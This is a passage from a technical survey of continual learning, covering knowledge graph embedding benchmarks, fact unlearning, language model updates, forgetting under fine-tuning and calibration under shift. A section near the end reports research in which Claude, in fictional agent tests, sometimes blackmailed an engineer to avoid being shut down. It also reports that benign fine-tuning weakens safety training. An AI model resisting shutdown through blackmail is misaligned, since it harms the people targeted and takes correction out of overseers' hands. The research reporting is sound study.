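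The older protocol may also still be affecting new results. In *Multi-Faceted Continual Knowledge Graph Embedding for Semantic-Aware Link Prediction*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) give each entity separate vectors for different snapshots and weight them by their relevance to the question. They state that they rank against all entities observed so far, which sounds like the corrected protocol. Yet their ENTITY scores for two older methods, 0.253 for incDE and 0.239 for FastKGE, are identical to the uncorrected scores from Pons and colleagues, rather than the corrected 0.186 and 0.179. If the comparison used the old candidate lists, the new method's near-tie with retraining (0.261 against 0.264) may disappear under the corrected protocol.

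People want an alternative to retraining because it is slow. In the same study, on the final snapshot of one dataset, retraining took 899 seconds and the new method took 46. But on a larger graph from DBpedia, which grows from about 49,000 to 76,000 entities, the new method scored 0.125 and retraining scored 0.190.

### What happens when the candidates hardly change?

FACT and PS-CKGE come closest to having a fixed output space. Both include all 237 relations from the start, and the correction barely changes their scores. RELATION adds fewer entities than FACT, but it also adds 189 new relations, which bring new kinds of question. The table gives corrected MRR over all questions at the end of training.

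| Method | FACT | PS-CKGE |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.172 | 0.145 |
| Replay | 0.173 | 0.146 |
| EWC | 0.199 | 0.201 |
| FastKGE | 0.166 | 0.202 |
| SAGE | 0.215 | 0.214 |
| incDE | 0.213 | 0.219 |
| Retraining | 0.204 | 0.214 |

So forgetting can occur without new candidates. Pons and colleagues measure it as the relative fall in corrected MRR with each later update, which was about 12% for fine-tuning on both datasets.

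EWC closed over 80% of the gap between fine-tuning and retraining on both datasets, while replay closed at most 3%. On Split MNIST, replay did far better than EWC. This may be because every image passes through the same weights, so replaying one image can protect many others. In a knowledge graph embedding, a stored triple has vectors for only two entities and one relation. Replaying it does little for entities outside the buffer, whereas EWC protects every old vector.

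Even simple forms of protection suit this structure. LKGE, a method from Cui and colleagues, weights the penalty on moving an entity's vector by the share of its facts that are old, so an entity with 30 old facts and 10 new ones gets a weight of 0.75. The method needs only a count of facts for each entity and relation. It scored 0.208 on FACT and 0.209 on PS-CKGE, slightly above EWC.

FastKGE froze too much on FACT. It lost only about 1% per update, but finished below plain fine-tuning. Many of the new facts in FACT concern entities that already have vectors, and frozen vectors can't change to fit new facts.

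Five methods beat retraining on FACT after the correction, so retraining isn't an upper limit on these datasets. SAGE, which widens the vectors as the graph grows, did best on FACT, and incDE, which learns new facts in order of their closeness to the old graph, did best on PS-CKGE.

The kind of change matters even when the candidates stay the same. *Rethinking Continual Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2025), which introduced PS-CKGE, examines shifts in a graph's structural patterns. These shifts increased forgetting and also made new facts harder to learn, usually with the largest effect on facts whose patterns had changed most. *Elastic Weight Consolidation for Knowledge Graph Continual Learning* compared two ways of dividing FB15k-237 into tasks. Forgetting was 9.8 percentage points higher when each task covered a coherent subject than when the split was random, which produced little shift.

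### Fast learners and stable learners

Pons and colleagues also fine-tuned ten embedding models on ENTITY. Some, like TransE, add or rotate vectors to get from head to tail. Others, such as ComplEx and QuatE, multiply the vectors to get a score. The last column gives the average MRR on the facts of each later snapshot, measured just after the model learned them.

| Model | All questions at the end | First snapshot, initially | First snapshot, at the end | New facts when learned |
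|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransR | 0.188 | 0.295 | 0.270 | 0.183 |
| TransE | 0.226 | 0.339 | 0.215 | 0.298 |
| BoxE | 0.258 | 0.488 | 0.205 | 0.430 |
| RotatE | 0.295 | 0.407 | 0.223 | 0.442 |
| ComplEx | 0.112 | 0.354 | 0.058 | 0.378 |
| QuatE | 0.159 | 0.466 | 0.049 | 0.451 |

TransR, which maps entities into a separate space for each relation, kept over 90% of its initial score but learned new facts worst. QuatE learned new facts best but lost almost 90% of its initial score on the first snapshot. RotatE learned nearly as fast as QuatE, kept more than half of its initial score, and ranked first overall. Learning trades off against stability, but some models handle the trade-off much better than others. RotatE is a better choice than the more stable TransR for someone who needs the best answers across the whole graph.

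This experiment also raises a doubt about the main comparison. Fine-tuned TransE scored 0.226 here but only 0.143 on the same dataset in the main comparison, where retraining scored 0.211. Tuning seems to explain most of the difference, since Pons and colleagues searched for good learning rates and vector sizes for this experiment but used published settings for the specialised methods. A well-chosen learning rate may improve scores more than any of those methods. Retraining might also improve with tuning, so its lead on ENTITY has been shown only for the settings they tried.

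### Facts that expire

Every snapshot in these benchmarks contains all the earlier ones, so no fact ever stops being true. When a real fact stops being true, an undated question such as "Who is the US president?" undergoes concept shift, and its old and new answers conflict.

Temporal knowledge graphs avoid the conflict by adding a date to each triple, as in (?, president of, US, 2021). A model still has to learn to use the date, and *TIE* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) found that models often kept ranking expired answers highly.

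Their method (Time-aware Incremental Embedding) makes expiry part of the training data. At each time step it:

1. trains on facts that have just become true;
2. replays a sample of facts from the previous ten steps, with their original dates;
3. penalises large changes to the old vectors;
4. takes facts from those ten steps that no longer hold, gives them the current date, and trains on them with the label "false".

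So the model can learn that Trump was president in 2020 and that the same statement dated 2021 is false. The fourth step uses the loss −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to the expired fact. The loss falls from 2.3 when p is 0.9 to 0.1 when p is 0.1.

Wu and colleagues tested this on Wikidata12k, which has 12,554 entities and 24 relations. The table shows the percentage of current and expired answers that an embedding model with time-varying entity vectors ranked in its top ten. "Full batch" means fine-tuning at each step on all current facts and everything from the previous ten steps.

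| Training | Current answers in the top ten | Expired answers in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 31.9 | 12.5 |
| TIE | 34.9 | 8.8 |
| Full batch | 35.9 | 64.4 |

Training on more past data barely improved current answers and brought back many expired ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the full-batch model, because the current answers come from held-out test facts, while most of the expired ones were probably in its training data. But a user asking about the present would still see those expired answers.

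Adding the "false" labels to a model that already had the penalty on changes cut expired answers from 13.1% to 9.6%, but it also lowered current answers from 34.1% to 33.3%. The full method, TIE, didn't help with every embedding model. With HyTE, which applies the same time adjustment to all entities, it left slightly more expired answers in the top ten than fine-tuning did (35.0% against 33.5%). Mirtaheri and colleagues add that TIE's coarse time steps, such as years, can blur the order of events in graphs built from news.

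Newer methods remove facts from an embedding after training. *Unlearning of Knowledge Graph Embedding via Preference Optimization* (2025) introduced GraphDPO, which trains a model to rank alternative triples above outdated or incorrect ones while keeping the rest of the graph. Deletion is difficult because the remaining facts may imply the deleted one.

In *When Forgotten Facts Return*, Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026) found a further problem that appears only when the graph keeps growing. After they deleted facts from an embedding and continued training it on other true facts, it recovered some of the deleted ones. A model that had never seen the deleted facts also recovered some of them by inference when given the same further training, so only the edited model's extra recovery counts as a failure. This extra recovery is called *leakage*. For example, if MRR on the deleted facts rises by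 0.15 in the edited model and by 0.05 in the other, the leakage is 0.10.

With TransE on FB15k-237, GraphDPO at first ranked the deleted facts almost as low as the comparison model did, but further training undid roughly all of the deletion's effect. To lower a fact's rank, GraphDPO moves the vectors of its two entities, which also worsens the scores of true facts about them. Later training restores those scores by moving the vectors back, which raises the deleted fact's rank again.

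Fazel and colleagues' own method predicts this repair and chooses changes that should survive it. Compared with the strongest earlier method, it reduced leakage by 46% to 63% on FB15k-237 and by 50% to 82% on a second graph. Some leakage remains, so an operator who deletes a fact should check for it again after later updates.

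## What happens when a language model is updated on newer data?

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers usually fix the list of tokens before training, so the possible answers stay the same when they update the model, but the right continuation of a text may change.

If people start using new slang to ask an old question, such as who runs the country, the inputs change but the answer stays the same, which is covariate shift. Concept shift occurs when the answer to the same question changes. For example, the correct answer to "Who is the UK prime minister?" changed from Rishi Sunak to Keir Starmer in July 2024, and no model given only the question can be right both before and after the change. Updating a language model is therefore domain-incremental learning for some of its text, but a harder problem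 where the correct answers have changed.

### Why perfect retention is the wrong goal

As with any concept shift, a forgetting score penalises a model for dropping outdated answers. If ten of 100 answers change in a year, a model that keeps all its old answers shows no forgetting but gets only 90 right.

The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes the aim as updating outdated facts while retaining those that don't depend on time. Testing this requires questions sorted by whether their answers have changed. Adding a date to the question removes the conflict between old and new answers, as in temporal knowledge graphs, but people rarely include one.

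### 114 months of web pages

Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, regularly releases new collections of pages. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) used 114 of these collections, from May 2013 to July 2024, as a sequence of tasks. They trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the first collection, then updated the models on each later one in turn. In runs totalling 220 billion tokens, the first stage used half of the tokens and each later update used about 1 billion.

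Most of their replay experiments used one of two rules. Under the first, every month so far supplies an equal share of the tokens, so by the hundredth month only 1% are new. Under the second, the newest month always supplies half, and the earlier months split the rest equally.

They also varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In the basic schedule, it rises to the same peak at the start of each month, then falls along a cosine curve. The best peak was a thirtieth of the peak used for the first collection. A second schedule also lowers the peak from month to month, so later updates change the model less.

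For comparison, Li and colleagues retrained a model from scratch seven times, about once every two years. The table shows results for 3-billion-parameter models, with 440 billion tokens for each updated model. Each score is a model's average −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual next token, minus the same average for a model retrained on every month. Lower is better, and 0.05 means the model gave the right tokens about 5% less probability.

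| Training | Older months | Newest month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay, same peak every month | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| No replay, falling peak | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
| LwF | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| EWC | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 |
| Replay, equal shares | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Replay, half new | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Replay, half new, falling peak | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
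| Retraining every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Replay prevented nearly all the forgetting, EWC prevented about a third, and LwF prevented none. Giving every month an equal share of the training tokens protected old months slightly better than reserving half for the newest month, but it left too few tokens to learn the newest month well. With half the tokens reserved for the newest month and a falling peak learning rate, the updated model performed as well as a retrained model on older months and better on newer ones.

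The updated model also needed 2.6 times less compute than the seven retrained models, which used 1.16 trillion tokens in total. Updating saved compute because each model built on the previous one, whereas retraining started from scratch every two years. But the last retrained model had seen only 220 billion tokens, half as many as the updated model had by then. With 220 billion tokens, the same update method did worse than retraining, both on older months (0.025) and on the newest month (0.055).

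### Why the best amount of replay varies

The best share of old data depends on the subject. The next table gives scores, all at the same peak learning rate, on test material from around the date of the model's newest data. PyTorch and NumPy are programming libraries, and Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer site for programmers.

| Subject | No replay | Replay, half new | Replay, equal shares |
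|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 |
| Stack Overflow answers | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Mathematics answers | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 |

PyTorch came out in 2016, so web pages from 2013 to 2015 can't help a model predict PyTorch documentation, and replaying them uses tokens that could have gone to newer pages. NumPy dates from 1995, and the early web pages contain a lot about it. For mathematics, pages from before February 2016 were the most useful.

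Li and colleagues also tested changed and unchanged passages of Wikipedia separately, scoring only the names in them. Half-new replay made the score for the newest month slightly worse on changed passages (0.029, against 0.026 without replay) and slightly better on unchanged ones (0.027, against 0.031). We would expect this pattern if replay preserves old facts whether or not they are still true, but the differences are tiny. Lowering the peak learning rate without replay did better on both kinds of passage. The scores also don't measure whether a model would give a user the name of the current prime minister or the previous one.

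Using a single replay share for the whole web is a compromise. *When to Review* (2026) instead uses spaced repetition, the method behind many flashcard apps. Each old document has a due date, and a training step can replay only documents that are due, up to a cap on old material. The new data include only the sentences that changed between two versions of a Wikipedia article, which avoids using tokens on unchanged text.

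### Updating models that already exist

*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) updated six openly available models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on educational web pages collected after each model's original training data ended. It tested the models on questions generated from daily news.

Five of the six models improved on questions about events after the cutoff, and five improved on questions about earlier events. Average accuracy on 13 general benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the original for every model. Öncel and colleagues attribute the lack of forgetting mainly to overlap between web collections. Only 30–40% of the web addresses in each new collection are new, so training on it also replays many old pages.

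On multiple-choice questions, the six models gained an average of 4.1 points on events after the cutoff and 0.5 points on earlier ones. On true-or-false questions, however, the three models that improved most gained more on the earlier events. Learning new facts can't explain that, but these models may simply have become better at answering true-or-false questions.

Averages also hide a good deal of movement in both directions. For OLMo2-7B, 26.0% of the true-or-false questions about earlier events went from wrong to right, and 9.3% went from right to wrong. Across 191 comparisons, Öncel and colleagues fitted the line

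lost = 0.60 · gained + 2.5

with both quantities in percentage points. An update that corrects 20% of answers would therefore be expected to spoil about 14.5%. Some of those losses are probably not lost knowledge. Two models guessing independently on true-or-false questions would each be right on 25% of questions where the other was wrong. A user who had relied on one of the old answers would still notice the change (the next section returns to this).

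### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

After training a model on general text, developers teach it particular skills in further stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers, often written by people or by another model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Researchers call data *on-policy* when it comes from the model being trained.

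In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use with a 3-billion-parameter language model, and on a robot simulation. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning a new task and keeping earlier abilities. Models trained with reinforcement learning learned the new tasks with almost no loss on unrelated benchmarks, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning lost much more for the same gain.

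Their explanation is that many different ways of answering can solve a task, and reinforcement learning ends at one close to the original model. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on the new task's inputs x:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ over answers y of π₀(y|x) · log[π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

Here π₀ denotes the original model's probabilities and π the new model's. The sum is zero if the probabilities are identical, and it grows quickly when the new model assigns very little probability to an answer the original often gave.

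In their smallest experiment, a network sees a handwritten digit and may name any digit that is even or odd to match. Suppose it sees a 4 and starts with probabilities of 60% for "4", 20% for "8" and 20% for "9". Both of these new models are right 99% of the time:

| | "4" | "8" | "9" | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Keeps the balance between 4 and 8 | 74.25% | 24.75% | 1% | 0.43 |
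| Learned from examples labelled "8" | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.74 |

Reinforcement learning tends towards the first solution because it strengthens right answers the model already gives. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards whichever solution the training examples show. In this experiment, a curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34–58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

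Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether forgetting depends on the training method itself or on the answers it leads to. They calculated the set of correct labels closest to the original network's own answers and used it for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know why a large divergence on the new task damages old skills, or whether the relationship holds in the largest models.

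### Replications and objections

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the explicit penalty on divergence from the original model usually made little difference, so the advantage seemed to come from on-policy data. Supervised fine-tuning on answers the model had generated before training still caused forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data substantially reduced forgetting.

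They also built a toy model that shows why the result isn't obvious. If a single bell curve has to cover both old and new answers, supervised fine-tuning forgets slightly less than reinforcement learning, losing 0.64 of its overlap with the old answers against 0.70. With separate curves for old and new answers, supervised fine-tuning takes probability away from the old curve, while reinforcement learning moves the new curve and leaves the old one largely intact. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that, in a similar model, supervised fine-tuning on new data alone drives the weight of the old curve to zero, even though the model could represent both, and that replay prevents this.

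The most serious objection is that supervised fine-tuning may have looked bad because researchers used the wrong settings. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) lowered the learning rate and the number of examples per training step. On a tool-use task, this reduced the score on the new skill by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 more points on old ones. They also repeated the case where Chen and colleagues had seen supervised fine-tuning cause the most forgetting, and found settings that matched reinforcement learning with essentially no forgetting. Chen and colleagues had concluded that a lower learning rate couldn't reach the same performance, but they had compared only two rates.

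Joshi and colleagues mainly compare their method with self-distillation, an on-policy method that learns from example answers. The model writes its own answer, and a copy of the model that has seen the example guides each token. They chose settings by adding the gain on the new task to the change on old ones. The table lists the gain, then the average loss on old skills, in points.

| New task | Supervised fine-tuning | Self-distillation |
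|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 / 2.7 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 |

Self-distillation and supervised fine-tuning are about equal on the first two tasks, but self-distillation is clearly better on the bar exam, where it gained 18.5 points and supervised fine-tuning gained 7.3 when the loss on old skills was limited to 3 points. So on-policy data isn't necessary for learning without much forgetting, but it helps on some tasks and makes the results less sensitive to the choice of settings.

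None of this refutes the KL explanation, since a lower learning rate may also keep a model closer to the original. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) challenges it more directly, because its reinforcement-learning model retained more old skill than its supervised one despite a larger KL divergence. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) proposes instead that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting because it changes the weights more. But Shenfeld and colleagues found that weight changes predict forgetting poorly, and Joshi and colleagues couldn't use them to identify the runs that would forget badly. On present evidence, KL is the better predictor, but it doesn't hold in every case.

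### Lost knowledge or lost access?

A model that gives a wrong answer may still have retained the fact. Zheng, Cai and colleagues tested this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) with invented biographies, so they knew which facts a model had seen.

1. They trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 people.
2. They taught it to answer questions about those people.
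3. They trained it on questions about 20,000 new people.

Accuracy on the first group of people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. Zheng and colleagues then briefly retrained the model on questions about half of this group and tested it on the other half. It scored 96%, even at the end of the third stage. Training on questions about some people can't teach a model the birthdays of others, so the model must have retained most of the facts. Zheng and colleagues call this *spurious forgetting* and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply stored knowledge to the task.

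Freezing the model's lowest layers during the third stage raised final accuracy on the original people from 11% to 44%. EWC reached 13%, and replaying 20% of the old questions reached 77%. (In Ramasesh and colleagues' image classifiers, by contrast, the highest layers did most of the damage.)

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) describes how training on new facts can make a model get old ones wrong. Suppose a model's scores for someone's home town are 5 for Boston, the right answer, 3 for Denver and 2 for Leeds, and all the new facts have British cities as answers. Early training raises the scores of British cities for *everyone*. If it adds 4, Leeds reaches 6 and beats Boston. Boston still scores higher than Denver, and subtracting the 4 from the British cities restores the right answer.

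In a small transformer, removing this shared shift eliminated the sudden collapse, and the model forgot individual facts only slowly. In some cases, it partly recovered the old answers without any replay of old data. Once the model had learned the new facts individually, the shared shift no longer helped, and further training partly reversed it.

They then tested OLMo 2 1B, a model pretrained on real text. Old facts recovered by themselves when the new facts were about invented people with random attributes, but not when they were about real products, whose manufacturer can be partly guessed from the product type. In both cases, removing one direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts but somewhat reduced accuracy on the new ones. This is only one pretrained model, and the effect may be weaker on ordinary data. The results suggest that a few old examples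 can sometimes be enough to repair what looks like a huge loss, although users get wrong answers until someone makes the repair.

### Can a model lose its safety training?

Developers also train models to behave in certain ways, such as refusing to help with serious harm. Later training can weaken this behavior, just as it weakens arithmetic. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned two older models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, on harmless mathematics, sentiment and programming data. Attempts to make the models produce harmful answers then succeeded more often. The paper treats this as catastrophic forgetting and adapts continual-learning methods to prevent it.

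Joshi and colleagues included two safety tests among their nine groups of old skills. Safety, programming, mathematics and following instructions were among the abilities that fell most at high learning rates, while multiple-choice knowledge was fairly stable. Most of these abilities rose and fell together across settings. In their main experiments, three tests (general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests) led to the same choice of settings as all nine groups, so checking a model's conduct after an update need not require many tests.

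Some of this loss may also be spurious. Zheng and colleagues reduced a model's score on a safety test from 100% to 0% with ten training examples, then restored it to about 99% with ten examples of refusals. So little data is unlikely to have erased and rebuilt everything the model had learned about safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed reasons for this fragility, including that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer and a small share of the weights.

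### Does good conduct carry over to new situations?

Conduct can also fail because training never covered the situation. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. In fictional tests where it acted as an agent with tools and a goal, it sometimes behaved badly, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In this report's terms, chat and agent work are two domains, and good conduct in chat didn't fully transfer to agent work.

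Training Claude on cases like the test reduced bad behaviour on such tests but not on separate automated audits, so the test became less useful as a warning while much of the problem remained. About 10,000 examples of Claude declining to misbehave lowered the rate on the tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which it also explained its ethical reasoning lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set lowered it to about 1%.

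A different dataset, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, worked better. With 3 million tokens of these conversations, the model did as well on the original test as it had with 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and it did better on an older version of the audit. The quality of the answers also mattered, since the rate of bad behaviour rose from about 1% to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how it should behave).

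The developer ran these tests on its own models, which are no longer recent, and a low rate in a fictional dilemma can't guarantee good conduct elsewhere. But the improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, so further training doesn't always undo good conduct. Earlier training also matters. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different values, then gave both the same training in conduct, and the models generalised from it differently.

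## Do confidence scores and past answers stay dependable as data change?

An update can make a model more accurate on average but less reliable for some of its users. Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans, 900 from hospital A and 100 from hospital B. The old version is right on 93% of A's scans and 63% of B's, or 90% overall. An update raises accuracy to 96% at A and lowers it to 46% at B. Overall accuracy rises to 91%, but the model is now wrong on most of hospital B's scans.

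It helps to separate reliability into four parts:

- *Average accuracy* is the share of all answers that are right.
- *Worst-domain accuracy* is the lowest accuracy on any single domain.
- *Calibration* is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.
- *Agreement between versions* is the extent to which an updated model keeps the old model's right answers.

A model can do well on some of these measures and poorly on others, whether average accuracy, accuracy on the worst domain, calibration or consistency with past answers. The baseline in the sound-classification challenge, for example, scored 18 points lower on its worst domain than on average. A model that is right on 90% of scans at every hospital, but 99% confident in each answer, has good accuracy everywhere and poor calibration. A model that is never updated keeps all its old answers, but its accuracy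 can still fall when a hospital buys a new scanner.

### Measuring calibration

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the answer it chooses. If the model is calibrated, its answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure of how far a model departs from this is *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there:

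ECE = Σ over bins b of (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total number. Take 1,000 predictions in two bins:

| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 600 | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| Low confidence | 400 | 60% | 65% | 5 points |

ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points. Over all 1,000 predictions, average confidence is 81% and accuracy is 77%. This gap is only 4 points because the underconfidence in one bin partly offsets the overconfidence in the other. ECE uses the absolute gap in each bin, so the bins can't offset each other.

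Errors can still cancel within a bin. Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to every answer, and half of its images were taken by day and half at night. If it is right on 95% of day images and 65% of night images, its overall accuracy is 80% and its ECE is zero, although its confidence is 15 points off in both domains. A low ECE on pooled data therefore can't show that the confidence is right in any one domain.

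A low ECE doesn't make predictions useful. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model can be perfectly calibrated by predicting the overall class frequencies for every input. If people click on a quarter of adverts, predicting a 25% chance of a click for every advert is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between them.

### How a shift breaks calibration

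Confidence scores can become wrong even if neither the model nor the labelling rule changes. The pedestrian detector from the section on distribution shift was right 91% of the time in summer and 79% in winter, when more images were dark. If it gives every answer 91% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated in summer but overconfident by 12 percentage points in winter.

If the model's confidence matched its accuracy on bright and dark images separately, it would stay calibrated in both seasons, because only the mix of images changes. Label shift is harder to handle because it can make even perfectly calibrated confidence wrong. In the earlier medical test example, positive results became much less likely to be right when fewer of the people tested were ill, so the confidence originally assigned to each result would no longer match its accuracy.

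### Temperature scaling

The simplest way to repair confidence after training is *temperature scaling*. A network's last layer gives each label a score z, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by one number, T, before that step:

p(label i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ over labels j of exp(z_j / T)

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. T = 2 has the same effect as the softening step in learning without forgetting, which turned 90% and 10% into 75% and 25%. Developers choose the T that maximizes the likelihood of the correct labels in a held-out validation set. Dividing all the scores by T doesn't change their order, so the model picks the same label and its accuracy stays the same.

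A temperature that corrects a network's confidence in one domain can fail in another. Suppose a two-label network has 90% confidence in every answer. If it is right on 75% of day images, T = 2 corrects its confidence exactly by lowering it to 75%. If it is right on only 60% of night images, T = 2 leaves it 15 points overconfident, and it needs a temperature of about 5.4 instead. In a third domain where it is right 90% of the time, its original confidence was correct, and T = 2 makes it 15 points underconfident.

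Fitting one temperature to day and night images together corrects the confidence only on average. A temperature of about 3 lowers the confidence to 67.5%, which matches the overall accuracy but is 7.5 points too low for day images and 7.5 points too high for night images.

### Calibration of a fixed model under shift

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of such methods on shifted data. They trained networks on ordinary photographs, then tested them on copies with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. A third dataset recorded clicks on adverts, and they replaced a varying share of its category codes with random ones to roughly imitate how codes appear and disappear over time. The table shows the median ECE over the shifted versions of each dataset, in percentage points.

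| Method | CIFAR-10 photographs | ImageNet photographs | Advert clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 12.7 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 7.2 | 11.3 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 4.3 | 8.5 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 | 3.2 | 10.0 |

(Dropout here means switching off random parts of the network at test time and averaging many predictions. An ensemble averages the predictions of separately trained networks.)

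Temperature scaling fitted on unshifted validation data still improved calibration on the photographs but worsened it on the adverts. It also became less effective as the distortions got stronger. For CIFAR-10, a quarter of the shifted versions had an ECE of at least 18.0 points with temperature scaling, compared with at least 11.0 for the ensemble.

The ensemble's advantage on photographs probably comes from disagreement between its members, since averaging their predictions lowers confidence where they disagree. Its larger size doesn't seem to be the reason, because doubling the width of a single network brought no improvement under medium or strong shift. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble, but they need five times the computation of a single network for every prediction.

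These networks are old, so we can't use the figures to judge how well calibrated a current model is. But the figures do show that a good calibration score on data like the training data is only weak evidence that a model will be well calibrated on other domains.

### Calibration during sequential training

In sequential training, the model changes as well as the data. Li, Piccoli and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad study of calibration in this setting, *Calibration of Continual Learning Models*, and one of their four benchmarks has a fixed output space. They trained a network on five Atari games to predict, from four consecutive frames, which action an expert game-playing program chose. Each game is a domain with 200,000 examples, and all five share the same list of actions. Some actions are common in one game and absent from another, so the benchmark is domain-incremental only under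 the looser definition, which lets label frequencies vary.

Besides fine-tuning and experience replay, they tested DER++, which stores the network's old output scores with each replayed example and trains the network to reproduce them. The last two columns of the table show ECE after temperature scaling. One version fitted the temperature on validation examples from the latest game only. The other, which Li and colleagues call *replayed calibration*, also used stored validation examples from earlier games.

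| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE | ECE, latest game's temperature | ECE, all games' temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 20.6 | 34.6 | 47.1 | 42.0 |
| Experience replay | 29.3 | 48.9 | 50.0 | 41.1 |
| DER++ | 32.4 | 12.5 | 7.3 | 6.1 |
| Joint training | 55.1 | 2.2 | | 1.5 |

Replay made the network more accurate but its confidence much less reliable. If the networks were overconfident in every bin, their average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which is about 55% for fine-tuning and 78% for replay. Repeated training on the buffer of only 4,000 examples may have raised the replay network's confidence. DER++ used a buffer of the same size, but it also trained the network to match its old scores, which reflected how uncertain its earlier predictions were.

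This result comes from one benchmark with three runs per method. On the other three benchmarks, which were class-incremental, replay improved both accuracy and calibration. We can therefore conclude that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration, but not that replay usually damages calibration when the output space is fixed.

Fitting a temperature to the latest game's data raised the fine-tuned model's ECE by 12.5 points. Adding old validation examples reduced the harm, but a single temperature still wasn't enough. A more flexible correction, with a separate multiplier and offset for each action, worked much better when it also used the stored examples. It lowered the replay model's ECE from 48.9 to 13.8 points, but also lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. The flexible correction may calibrate better because it can adjust for actions that are common in only some games.

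Li and colleagues also left the temperature in place during later training, so it could affect what the network learned next. On Split CIFAR-100, replay's accuracy fell from 40.4% to 23.2% with temperature scaling and to 15.3% with replayed calibration. Temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged only if developers remove it before they resume training.

Serra and Buettner (2025) later showed why a single temperature falls short. They calculated the best temperature for each task after class-incremental training and found that it varied among the older tasks and was lower for the most recent ones. Existing methods that use one shared temperature sometimes made calibration much worse on individual tasks, even when they were meant to improve it overall. Serra and Buettner's method, DATS, instead estimates how far a batch of test inputs is from the latest task and sets the temperature accordingly.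 It uses one distance for the whole batch, so it would have trouble with a batch that mixed several domains.

Yun, Choi and Han (2026), in *MT-CC*, trained a network on ten groups of CIFAR-100 classes in sequence and found larger gaps between confidence and accuracy on older tasks. The network's overconfidence also grew with the margin between its two highest scores, so the answers that looked most certain needed the largest correction. A jointly trained network showed no such pattern.

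Their method sorts test inputs into groups and gives each group its own temperature. It chooses the group using the margin, the probabilities of all the labels, and the total probability of old classes compared with new ones. That last comparison isn't possible in domain-incremental learning, where every domain has the same classes. The margin is still available, but neither study tested whether these methods work when only the domain changes.

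### Sets of answers instead of one probability

*Conformal prediction* expresses uncertainty by giving a set of answers that should contain the right one, say, 90% of the time. For a model that predicts the length of a hospital stay, it works as follows:

1. Take past patients whom the model has not trained on, and record how many days each prediction was off.
2. Find the error that 90% of these patients stayed within, for example five days.
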